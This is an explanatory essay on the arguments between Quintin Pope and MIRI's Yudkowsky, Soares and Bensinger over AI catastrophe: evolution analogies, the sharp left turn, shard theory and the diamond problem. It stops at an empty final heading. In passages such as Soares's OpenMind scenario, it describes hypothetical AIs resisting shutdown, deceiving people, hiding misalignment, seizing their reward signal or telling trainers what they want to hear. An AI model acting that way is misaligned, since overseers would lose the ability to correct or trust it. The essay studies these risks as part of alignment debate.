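# Quintin Pope's arguments with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger

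## Who argued with whom, and what record survives

Since 2022 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, has argued in public with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger about whether advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe. All three are writers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and they expect an AI much more capable than people to kill everyone by default. Pope thinks this is very unlikely. The four argued on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that carried much of the early writing on AI risk; on the EA Forum, which belongs to the effective altruism movement; and on X.

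### The people

Around the time Pope graduated from the University of Rochester in 2019 with a degree in physics and applied mathematics, he feared that AI development would end badly by default. That autumn he began a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University, where he worked with Xiaoli Fern on how few words of a movie review one has to change before a language model classifies it as negative instead of positive. This work eased his fears, according to *The conscience of AI*, a profile the university published in February 2024. By then he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. In March 2023 his guess had been about 5%, though that number may cover more kinds of disaster. In the profile, he worries more about who controls the technology, whether governments use it for censorship, and whether it could freeze a society's values in place.

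Pope is also an alignment researcher himself. By March 2023 he had been posting on LessWrong for more than two years, and he had developed shard theory with Alex Turner, a fellow alignment researcher. The theory holds that values are made up of many decision-making habits, which are built up by reward and triggered by particular contexts. In September 2023 he won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work. In his essay he argued against the "sharp left turn", Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.

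Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 and has done more than anyone to spread the argument that AI could destroy humanity. His *A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect this. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he doubts that machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue a goal its builders choose. He now argues, without much hope, for using policy to stop the technology: "There is just nothing else left."

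Soares was MIRI's executive director for years, later became its president, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. Bensinger ran MIRI's research communications for years and has often defended its views online.

### The ideas they argue about

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers choose a training objective, a rule for scoring outputs, and a computer searches for numbers that score well. A language model's first objective is to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. The error, which researchers call the loss, is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

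The search goes in small steps. For each number in the network, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then it nudges all the numbers at once in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for the numbers and L(θ) for the loss, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, collects all those slopes and η is a small step size. This is gradient descent. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples each time, because using all the text at every step would cost far too much. After this stage developers normally add a shorter round of training in which a reward, often based on human ratings, takes the place of next-word prediction. Pope told AXRP, an alignment podcast that interviewed him in June 2023, that most of a model's thinking ability comes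 from the prediction stage and that a relatively small amount of reward training then steers it. He thinks the human brain learns in much the same way.

The formula favours whatever numbers score well on the training examples. It doesn't specify what goals the finished network will have, if any. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and it can go wrong in at least two ways. The makers may choose an objective that leaves out something they care about. Or the objective may be fine, but the network may do well on it for a reason that later stops matching the objective.

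A program trained to escape from mazes where every exit is green could learn to seek exits or to seek green things. Both versions get identical scores in training, so gradient descent doesn't favor the one that seeks exits. In a new maze with a green wall and a white exit, the version that seeks green things will go to the wall, and if it can plan, it will plan a route there. More generally, an inner optimizer is a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained system and may pursue something other than the training objective. MIRI's writers worry about a very capable inner optimizer that understands its situation and behaves well only as long as doing so serves its own goals.

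In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the distinction between "outer" alignment (choosing the right objective) and "inner" alignment (getting the network to adopt it). People often read this distinction back into Yudkowsky's older essays, and he objects. He told one critic that somebody else invented it years after the essay under discussion, and that he does not consider it a clean division even though he sometimes uses the words.

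The two sides are closer on whether an AI adopts its training objective as a goal than the tone of their exchanges suggests. In item 16 of *A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective. Pope agrees, at least about present systems. He said on the AXRP podcast that GPT-4 was trained to predict text but that predicting text is not its goal, insofar as it has goals at all. They disagree about what a network learns instead and how much its trainers can control that.

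Natural selection resembles a training process because it repeatedly keeps the variations that do well by a single measure and discards the rest. The measure is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Humans came out of this process but do not try to maximise that measure. They use contraception, and they like sugar and friendship for their own sake. Yudkowsky was already writing about this gap in 2007, and he relies on it heavily in item 16, since evolution is the one known case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence.

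MIRI's writers draw two conclusions from the comparison. One is that a trained AI, too, will end up with goals that differ from its training objective. The other, which Soares argued for in 2022, is that abilities can jump suddenly, because human technology took off very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope rejects both, but either could be true without the other, since an AI could acquire strange goals gradually or might keep its existing goals after its abilities jumped.

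### The exchanges

Pope and the MIRI writers answered each other directly on these occasions:

- July 2022, LessWrong: Pope to Soares, in a comment.
- March 2023, LessWrong: Pope and Yudkowsky, under an essay by Pope.
- Late 2023, EA Forum: Soares and Pope, over an essay that Pope wrote with Nora Belrose, a fellow machine-learning researcher.
- March 2024, LessWrong: Pope and Yudkowsky, under an essay by Yudkowsky.

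Much of the argument sits elsewhere, in essays that take up the other side's position without being part of a conversation. Pope published three of these:

- 13 August 2022: *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment*, which quotes item 16 of Yudkowsky's list and disputes it.
- 11 April 2023: the prize essay, Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.
- 27 February 2024: *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, with Belrose.

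*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the essay of Pope's that got the most attention, replied to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless. Pope wrote it partly because he had seen people complain that optimists never engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. Yudkowsky commented that the essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope offered his remarks on whether current AI improves itself, and Yudkowsky answered that Pope had misunderstood him. Yudkowsky also found it odd that anyone would respond to an unrehearsed podcast rather than *A List of Lethalities*, and suggested choosing one item from the list. Pope replied that he had done that seven months earlier.

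Pope's complaint was fair. The August 2022 essay does what Yudkowsky asked for, but it drew 15 comments on LessWrong, while the podcast essay drew 233. Pope had also told Yudkowsky, in the same reply that named his "strongest" point, that he would most like to hear about evolution. Yudkowsky took up the other subject in a short answer, clarifying that he had meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him, and he added the correction to his essay, along with an argument that the corrected claim was wrong too.

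A year later, Yudkowsky and Pope disagreed about what had happened. Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (14 March 2024) is a dialogue in which the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme tells investors to ignore theory and look at the returns so far. Some readers took it as a swipe at AI optimists, and one complained that Yudkowsky was writing parables instead of answering Pope's criticisms. Pope commented that he stood by nearly everything in the podcast essay and had never received a response to the one on item 16. He added that he didn't hold this against Yudkowsky, since he hated arguing on the site himself.

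Yudkowsky at first disputed this, saying he remembered Pope choosing an item from the list and remembered answering it. He then checked and added a correction saying that the point he had answered was the one about the podcast. So he had not refuted Pope's statement, at least as of March 2024. Yudkowsky also said that the dialogue was not about Pope unless Pope had been shouting "Empiricism!", and that he had in mind some of the "e/accs", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. A commenter who posts as tailcalled thought Yudkowsky should also answer the corrected version of the self-improvement argument, while calling Pope's correction "very silly". Yudkowsky did not answer that version in the exchange.

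### Whom to answer

LessWrong readers disagreed in March 2023 about whether Yudkowsky was obliged to do more. Several were angry that Yudkowsky, who tells critics to read his work first, would dismiss one who had. Others pointed out that he had already debated at length with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, all well-known alignment researchers, and that asking a critic for his best argument is a reasonable way to limit the time he spends. The second group has a point about time, but the method only works if the critic's best argument is also the one that matters most, and Pope had said that his was not.

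In another LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky complained that somebody objects no matter which arguments he chooses to answer. As a fix, he wished for a system in which people bid money on the arguments they most want him to address. He might collect the money for writing a careful reply, though he would consider the time it took as well as the size of the bid. Even if he weren't paid, he thought, the bids would establish which arguments are considered best by people who care enough to spend money. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, liked the idea enough to save it for the site's developers. Yudkowsky was talking to Raemon, so the comment should not be read as a verdict on Pope.

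Another user, Christopher King, proposed a cheaper scheme. Yudkowsky would set a price, perhaps a dollar, that anyone could pay to recommend something to him. If the piece was worth reading, he would return the dollar plus a few cents. Readers had tried something similar in the comments on Pope's podcast essay, where one suggested that a prediction market should decide whether Yudkowsky read it, and another opened a market.

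### What survives

The forum record is incomplete, and some of what survives was written hastily. Soares presented his comments on the essay by Pope and Belrose as a "quick take", posted because he had nothing more polished. Pope replied that he had "only briefly skimmed this response", and then accused Soares of having skimmed the essay. He may have been right, but such a hasty exchange is a poor basis for deciding who had the better argument. It does show which claims each man thought the other had misread.

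The record on X is much worse. Some of Pope's writing there survives because he copied it to the forums, including a long criticism of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher outside MIRI who had written about AIs that deceive their trainers. Other threads survive as links with a partisan's summary. For example, beneath one of Yudkowsky's comments, a user called Noosphere89 links to a thread in which Pope challenged Liron Shapira, a podcaster who shares MIRI's pessimism, for treating the case against alignment as if it were as well established as thermodynamics. Noosphere89, who was arguing Pope's side at the time, says Shapira retreated to a weaker claim.

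None of these forum comments reproduces Pope's threads on X with Yudkowsky or Bensinger, so we cannot determine what they argued there or who conceded any points.

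## Does human evolution predict a sharp left turn?

Soares described the sharp left turn in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), a post that Bensinger helped him write. He expects some team to eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thinks nobody will have trained it for its most impressive feats, just as humans landed on the moon without first being bred for rocket engineering. He predicts that the AI's good behaviour will prove shallow and break down during this same leap in capabilities.

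### Why abilities would outrun alignment

The argument begins with an "attractor well", Soares's term for a state that learning systems tend to fall into from many starting points. According to the argument, very different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons have a simple logical structure, just as a few laws of arithmetic cover every case of people sharing out apples. Once an AI has learned enough of that structure, it can apply it to unfamiliar problems, and it gets better results wherever it does.

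Accurate thinking helps with almost any goal, so the pull towards it doesn't determine which goals an AI will have. Soares sees no similar pull towards the goals its makers want. He also thinks that as the AI gets better at thinking, it will lose some of what they trained into it. An AI with almost any goal can work out that it won't achieve that goal if somebody switches it off, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way. Soares expects the AI to lose this habit, much as a person loses a mistaken belief about sums after learning arithmetic properly.

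He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities jump. It had also been trained not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that training still works, presumably because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the AI becomes willing to deceive people to avoid it.

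Soares uses evolution to support both halves of this story. His "central analogy" for alignment failing is that apes ate and mated out of hunger and pleasure, and when their descendants became able to reason about spreading their genes, they didn't start eating for that reason. He also uses evolution as evidence that abilities can jump. Some people tell him that before a small team has a world-threatening AI, a larger actor such as a government will have a slightly weaker one and will use it to stop any single AI from taking control of the future. He answers that humans are the one real example of intelligence developing, and that they abruptly surpassed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Humans did this without redesigning their own brains, so he doesn't think an AI would have to improve itself before its abilities could jump.

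Soares mentioned the usual reply, that humans owe their power to the invention of culture and that nothing comparable is left to invent, but declined to argue further. Pope's April 2023 essay makes more or less that argument in full.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope argues that the animals of one generation take billions of small learning steps in their lifetimes, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in the species' genes reaches the next generation. People learn in much the same way, but they pass some of what they learn to their children through culture, so each generation can start from better material than the last.

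To estimate how much this matters, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution makes one update in that time. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn gets into the culture, culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes. This estimate is very rough because it counts a brain update and an evolutionary update equally, though Pope thinks brain updates are probably worth more. In later comments he often used a factor of about a billion, which leaves out the loss in transmission.

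On this account, brains improved smoothly for a long time, without any small change that suddenly made humans general thinkers. The improvements didn't matter much until people could pass on what they learned to the next generation.

AI training has no comparable loss to fix. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived models. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the one before, so little is lost. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together would come to 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of the newest one. Recovering that 11% would help, but far less than culture helped humans.

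For the human jump to happen again by the same mechanism, Pope argues, a developer would have to:

1. build an inner optimizer whose own training objective makes no mention of human values;
2. give it roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer;
3. let it run without any supervision or intervention from the outer optimizer.

Pope uses "inner optimizer" to mean the brain's basic learning process, including the rewards it responds to, and not the person with plans and desires who results from it. Those rewards favour things like sex, which used to lead to offspring, but probably never the spread of genes itself.

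He considers the three conditions absurd even for an AI developer who cares only about making AI powerful. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn nothing from its explosions. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, but it hasn't produced gains on anything like this scale. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later researchers removed almost all of that computation and got about the same performance.

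### Two other ways to get sudden gains

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI abilities. He reserves the term "sharp left turn" for a case where AI suddenly becomes more general and its existing alignment breaks at the same time. He names two routes to a fast takeoff that have nothing to do with evolution. AIs could do AI research, with progress accelerating around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they could seek out their own training data, for example by running very fast cycles of biology experiments to get better at bioengineering.

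He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Weak forms of both already exist, so developers can experiment on them. He also doubts that an AI would become good at everything at once, since humans became versatile by slowly collecting knowledge about one field after another.

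Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts that no pairing of a technique with an advance would go catastrophically wrong. For instance, the settings for training a model from human feedback might stop working well when its architecture changes, but ordinary engineering could fix that. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because they may need to be rebuilt for each new design. He also urges people to measure how much the advances interfere with the techniques by testing random pairs.

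The list is weaker support than it looks. It includes better number formats, ways to spread training over many machines, and improved training schedules. These make models cheaper or somewhat better, but Soares worries about an AI that can suddenly do things no earlier one could. Pope has said that the list concerns only whether AI-run research would itself cause misalignment. It does offer some evidence on that narrower question, provided that AIs make the same kinds of advances as people, only faster.

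Pope considers it riskier for AIs to choose their own training data, because a model's values come mostly from its data, and models that repeatedly train on other models' output could drift away from human values. He still thinks this risk is manageable. Training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, and an AI can only refine its data so far before it needs new experiments.

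### Replies to the essay

Soares, Bensinger and Yudkowsky have no known replies under the essay on either forum. On the EA Forum, one reader thanked Pope and another, yefreitor, objected, pointing out that farming societies later pulled away from other human groups in a second jump. Yet the essay was aimed at MIRI. Pope made the same case in an EA Forum comment about "Nate / Elizer / others" who expect a sharp left turn.

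The closest thing to an answer from MIRI's side predates the essay. In 2022 Bensinger shared a statement by Ronny Fernandez, who had written on Twitter that he disliked evolution analogies except as illustrations. Fernandez didn't think they were what had convinced the people who use them, and they hadn't convinced him. He argues instead that ideal agency has a short description, so many paths lead to something close to it, while human values have a long one, so an AI with goals we would like is a small target.

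Fernandez's argument is Soares's argument about the well, without the comparison to human evolution. It makes Pope's essay less damaging to MIRI, but it is hard to reconcile with what Soares wrote in 2022. He called the analogy central and cited the human jump in capabilities to answer people who doubted that one AI could pull ahead. Fernandez may be right about how people came to their beliefs, but Soares was still offering evolution to others as evidence, so Pope was entitled to attack it as evidence.

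Soares and Pope briefly discussed evolution in late 2023, in their exchange about the essay by Pope and Belrose. Pope replied that "Evolution analogies are bad" because evolution and machine learning differ in many specific ways that predictably lead to different results. Neither developed the culture argument further in that exchange.

Max H, a LessWrong user, argued the point more forcefully than anyone at MIRI. He objected that Soares's post never mentions gradient descent, and that future systems may gain many abilities in other ways. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop so that it can set itself tasks. People were improving Auto-GPT without retraining the model. Pope replied that his entire essay was about gains from sources other than gradient descent. He had described the feared jump as coming from an inner thing "which is not SGD" (stochastic gradient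 descent).

Pope was right about that. But Max H also objected that the sharp left turn is about what happens at human level and above, where an AI can reflect, deceive and have ideas no human has had, so AI in 2023 could not already be past it. He called Pope's version a strawman, and it's true that the idea of the well doesn't require Pope's ratio of a billion. However, Max H also wrote that the argument isn't about "extreme sharpness" in abilities, whereas Soares's post describes abilities leaping forward and alignment failing "in the same stroke".

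### How much evidence evolution gives

Pope later put his claim in terms of probability. Suppose that G is some general feature of learning systems that causes sharp left turns in AI as well as in evolution. Seeing the human jump should multiply the odds of G by

P(human jump | G) ÷ P(human jump | not G)

Pope reads Soares as putting the top figure at about 1 and the bottom one at about 0, which would make the human case very strong evidence. Pope thinks both are about 1, because the loss of learning between generations would have produced the jump anyway. That would make the ratio about 1, so the human case would not be evidence either way.

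So a lot depends on how sure one is of Pope's explanation. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought it was wrong. Many animals pass on information without genes, for example when the young copy their parents. If any species that managed this could easily make huge gains, he argued, other species should have built civilisations too. He offered several rival explanations for the human case, such as an arms race in which people needed ever larger brains to outwit one another, and concluded that nobody knows what happened.

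Pope replied that animals already pass on as much as those channels allow. A lioness can teach her cubs to hunt, but they will teach their own cubs roughly the same amount, so each generation gets a fixed head start and nothing accumulates. Human culture can pass on more with each generation. Kulveit answered that this makes it a story about a threshold that only humans have crossed, which Pope had not explained. Pope said he didn't need to explain it, because whatever other conditions may have been necessary, one had to be that a great deal of learning was being wasted, and that isn't the case in AI training.

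That is a good answer if the wasted learning was necessary, but Kulveit's doubts still bear on the formula. Someone who thinks the human jump had only an even chance of happening without G should double their odds of G. That would be evidence, though far weaker than Soares needs. Kulveit said that if Pope's argument failed, that still wouldn't make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn. Even Pope, who put "no evidence" in his title, wrote in one reply that human history provides "little evidence" for sudden gains in AI.

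Pope had said that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, objected to this standard in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He thought that it would rule out most arguments from past cases, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. He also asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that humans consciously tried to spread their genes. He thought this would surely make people less worried about AI, and that if so, the actual history should count as some evidence.

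Pope replied that in most pairs of facts, neither is evidence about the other, giving the example of the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme. He granted that evolution and AI share some causes, but said that tracing them gives only obvious lessons, such as that more optimization power brings faster progress. He considered Mowshowitz's imaginary history close to impossible and said it would break his models of how learning systems gain abilities. This doesn't fully answer the point. If a different past would have changed his forecast, then the actual past is part of the support for it, even if only because it fits models he already holds.

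### Does chain-of-thought revive the analogy?

Language models now often write out a long chain of thought before they answer a hard problem, and developers reward them when the answer is right. After this became common, a reader who returned to Pope's essay asked whether this kind of training more or less meets his three conditions. The model does a great deal of thinking within each chain, and the training may depend only on the result.

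Another reader, who had stopped using evolution analogies because of the essay, saw two differences. Training can adjust a model based on what is in its chain of thought, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each new chain with whatever it has already learned about human values. The same reader expected developers to give up the first advantage, since human language is probably not the best medium for every problem and models may come to reason in a form nobody can read.

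Chains of thought seem to weaken Pope's argument about supervision more than his argument about wasted learning. A developer who rewards only correct answers has chosen not to supervise the thinking, which is part of Pope's third condition. But his explanation of the human jump depends on learning being lost, and a model that gets a reward keeps some of what worked. AIs that leave useful notes or training data for their successors would be a closer parallel to culture. Pope had already conceded that AIs refining their own data resembles culture more than his other route does.

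### What is left of the sharp left turn

If Pope is right about evolution, Soares loses his one historical example of a jump, and his prediction rests only on the well, the idea that different kinds of training may all lead towards the same good reasoning. Even if they do, that doesn't determine how fast models get there. It could take many years, with each model a little further along than the last. Developers might then notice shutdown training beginning to fail in one model and repair it before building the next.

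Pope's argument about culture doesn't refute the claim that good reasoning doesn't determine an AI's goals, because that claim never depended on how quickly human capabilities grew. Soares could accept everything Pope writes about culture and still expect alignment to fail. Even a gradual failure would be hard to repair if it appeared only in AIs that could already hide it. These points seem to me to be the real disagreement once evolution is set aside, and the culture argument can't settle them.

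Yudkowsky and Soares still used evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly to argue about goals. Their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses the human taste for ice cream and artificial sweeteners to show how far a creature's desires can end up from what selection favoured. Pope disputes that use of evolution too, but for different reasons.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on brain-like AI, offered a reason, unrelated to evolution, to expect a jump. In a comment on Pope's essay, he wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, passed human level in days. Language models in 2023 had no comparable way to keep improving themselves. Byrnes argued that if somebody got this to work reliably,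 the gains could be abrupt and cover many fields at once.

Pope answered that in such learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a judge picks out the better ones, and the next model trains on those. The cycle can repeat for as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. It can repeat many times in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a proof can be checked. Pope thought most important fields were different, because there is no easy and reliable test of which scientific theory or military strategy is better. When Byrnes pressed him on jumps from new algorithms, Pope said that these were more likely than a repeat of the human jump, and that his essay was mainly about evolution.

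Byrnes later reviewed the whole debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI training, but he still takes seriously the worry that abilities will generalise further than alignment. His version of that worry centres on learning without a teacher.

Pope's other route, AI research by AIs, is hard to judge in advance. He expected any acceleration only around the time AIs begin contributing more to the research than people do, so steady progress before then is little evidence either way. Steady progress after that point would support his forecast of a less abrupt takeoff, but it wouldn't show whether AIs had stayed aligned.

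Soares wrote in 2022 that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the thresholds, but said he hoped to recognize them when he saw them. When Kulveit raised culture again in October 2023, Pope wrote that he didn't want to spend even more time arguing over the essay, and pasted in his old replies. He had told Mowshowitz that his views on takeoff speed in AI and evolution probably deserved their own post. As of April 2025, Pope had not published one on LessWrong.

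## Does training give an AI hidden goals?

Pope was already disputing what evolution shows about goals nine months before he published his essay on the sharp left turn. In July 2022 Soares posted *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, in which he reviews other researchers' plans and complains that most of them avoid addressing the sharp left turn. One of his test problems is how to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, since it is carbon atoms bonded in a regular lattice, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI. Developers could train it to make diamonds in many settings, but he says that once its abilities jumped it would "wander off and do some other thing", as humans did when they invented birth control.

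### One person's learning

Pope answered in a comment that Soares had picked the wrong comparison. He argued that evolution influenced people's goals only indirectly, by shaping how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and that each person's goals then formed over a lifetime. If you already know how a particular person learns, what they find rewarding and what they have lived through, you learn nothing more about their values from the fact that evolution selected for fitness. Pope thinks AI training is much more like that lifetime than like evolution. A month later, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) gave as one reason that genes can't directly change what a brain has learned, so evolution has to influence values indirectly, whereas gradient descent adjusts the learned thinking directly.

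There is also more data on human learning than on human evolution, because humans evolved once but billions of them have grown up, each with a slightly different brain and life. Pope roughly estimated that human learning should get 66% of the weight as evidence about how a system's goals relate to what trained it, evolution 4%, and everything else 30%, including economics, microbial ecology and existing machine learning. He granted that people are rather alike compared with the learning systems that could exist, but a single evolutionary history is an even narrower sample.

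Pope concluded from human lives that values follow fairly predictably from experience. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope didn't think this would change if that person became extremely powerful. He was less sure this would hold for everyone given that much power, because many people would ruin themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. This concession is bigger than it looks, because an AI that changes as it thinks about itself is close to what Soares fears.

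One reader objected that people go against their training all the time. His example was a gay man raised among hostile people, who hides what he wants and waits until he has the power to leave. Another commenter, Logan, replied with a thought experiment that Pope then took up. Suppose pressing a button would give you the greatest reward your brain can register but kill everyone else. If people only pursued reward, they would press it. Most wouldn't, because they decide using the values they already have, which include caring about other people. Logan added that anyone who pressed it once would want to press it again.

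Pope agrees that people don't end up pursuing the thing that trained them, and he considers this good news. A powerful AI that sought reward in every situation would probably seize control of its own reward signal. Developers instead need a predictable relationship between what they reward and what the AI comes to value, even if the two differ. The reader who had objected withdrew his comment and said shard theory now seemed more promising to him.

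The button example shows that values can differ from reward, which MIRI's writers also believe, but it doesn't show that developers could predict an AI's values. Another commenter made this objection too, arguing that human brains all have nearly the same reward circuits, and that the dog lover stays kind because compassion was built into them. Developers would have to find suitable circuits for an AI, and that search looks more like evolution. Someone on Pope's side replied that people blind from birth still acquire human values, so the process can't be very delicate. But blindness changes what a person perceives and leaves the reward circuits alone, so it is weak evidence about an AI with different circuits. They also suggested that developers could train on human judgements directly, which is a better answer because developers wouldn't have to copy the brain.

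A commenter pointed out that evolution looks like a terrible trainer only if you compare modern behaviour with genetic fitness. Prehistoric behaviour carried over well, since people told stories, made friends and ate then, and still do. AI developers choose the training environment as well as the objective, so they may be able to rely on similar carry-over. The commenter did not conclude that everything would be fine.

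Neither Soares nor Bensinger is known to have replied to Pope's comment, though Bensinger commented elsewhere under the post. None of the three MIRI writers commented on the August essay either.

### Shards and diamonds

Soares responded to shard theory in October 2022, but he was replying to Turner. Turner had taken up the diamond problem by describing how ordinary training could produce an AI that cares about diamonds. The AI first learns by prediction and by imitating people. It then does increasingly hard tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. After each success, it ends up near a diamond and receives a reward. By the end, one of its shards, the decision-making habits that make up its values, should favour diamonds.

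Soares thought that training an AI purely on diamonds would produce a stupid robot that steers towards diamonds. In his view, developers would have to add tasks that demand thought to get general intelligence, and rewarding those tasks would give the AI other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even its goal involving diamonds might really be aimed at glittering things, or at being near diamonds regardless of how many there were.

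Soares's main objection was about what happens when the AI starts to reflect. A mind with many partial values has to settle conflicts among them, and the result may depend on how it does so. Many people could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or might decide that the reluctance to kill face to face was the mistake. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it won't necessarily side with the enjoyment just because it is stronger. Soares saw no argument that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds.

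Turner replied that his curriculum already included tasks that require thinking. He agreed that the AI would also acquire other shards, and that the diamond shard might not form properly, which he saw as one of the main ways his story could go wrong. But he asked why an interest in glittering things should replace the interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it.

Turner argued that an AI motivated mostly by diamonds would consider where a change in its values would lead, and would reject the change if it foresaw fewer diamonds as a result. Shards with different aims could also bargain. If one kind of comet were better for making diamonds and another for making staples, an AI that wanted both could use each kind for the product it suited. Turner thought that a value such as hostility to a rival group was a special case, because it directly conflicts with other strong values, such as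 kindness.

This is a good reply if the diamond shard already influences how the AI plans changes to itself. One commenter doubted that it would, comparing shards to his own urge to eat ice cream when he sees it, which he doesn't regard as a deep moral value and would plan around. The AI might likewise plan around its diamond shard if other shards, perhaps ones for doing science or gaining power, are more closely tied to its planning. Another commenter suggested rewarding the AI for choosing diamonds while it reflects, so that reflection becomes one more trained context. That might work, but a reader worried that an AI could learn to give its trainers the conclusion they wanted.

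Readers also argued about the human case. One asked whether people stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful, expecting the answer to be no. Another replied that birth rates do tend to fall as education and income rise, and that a society whose birth rate stays below replacement eventually has no descendants. But most educated people still have children, which favors the first reader, so the human record doesn't support the idea that reflection quickly erases what a mind cared about before.

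Soares and Turner also disagreed about the purpose of the exercise. Soares said MIRI had posed the problem to find out how to aim a mind exactly, and that an AI that made a decent amount of diamond while doing many other things wouldn't teach us that. Turner thought exact diamond maximisers were unnatural and that MIRI had chosen a bad problem. He said he doubted that a new alignment technique was needed, so he wasn't offering one. Soares is not known to have replied to this, and Pope is not known to have taken part in the exchange.

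### The most face-like face

Two months earlier, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, August 2022) had set out the usual argument for AI catastrophe and listed what Grace saw as its gaps. One step in that argument is that training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it. Another is that an AI's values only have to be slightly wrong for the result to be terrible. Against the second step, Grace argued that computers trained on photographs now produce realistic faces without leaving out anything important, so they might learn human values equally well.

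On Twitter, Ronny Fernandez asked the three MIRI writers about her post, and Bensinger copied Soares's reply to LessWrong. On faces, Soares wrote: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

A commenter called cfoster0, rather than Pope, answered Soares. The face generators were trained by pitting two networks against each other: a generator that turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator that scores how real the image looks. If "most face-like" means the face produced by the generator's most probable input, you can find it by setting all the random numbers to zero, the centre of the bell curve they come from. The commenter posted the result from one such generator, which was an ordinary human face. He guessed that Soares meant the image that gets the highest possible score from a discriminator or a face classifier, but he didn't see why that mattered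 when nobody uses the models that way.

Another commenter defended the second meaning, arguing that an AI that optimises for something will look for whatever scores highest, however unusual, rather than a typical example. Others asked why anyone should expect that, since Grace had compared values with systems that imitate examples, and more computing power doesn't make those systems search for the highest score. The reply was that imitation alone doesn't take an AI beyond human ability, but training by reward can, and it often finds strange ways to score well.

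The two sides were therefore talking about different operations. Sampling from a model of faces gives a face, as Grace said. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest could give something grotesque. Nobody in the thread produced such an image, and one reader concluded that perhaps the participants didn't know what it looked like. Grace's comparison fits the prediction stage of a language model's training, and Soares's fits the reward stage better.

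Fernandez also objected to the comparison because people can tell instantly when a face is wrong but are much worse at judging whole futures. An AI could therefore learn from human judgements to produce plans that look wonderful but are awful, and good models of faces wouldn't help prevent this.

### Counting possible networks

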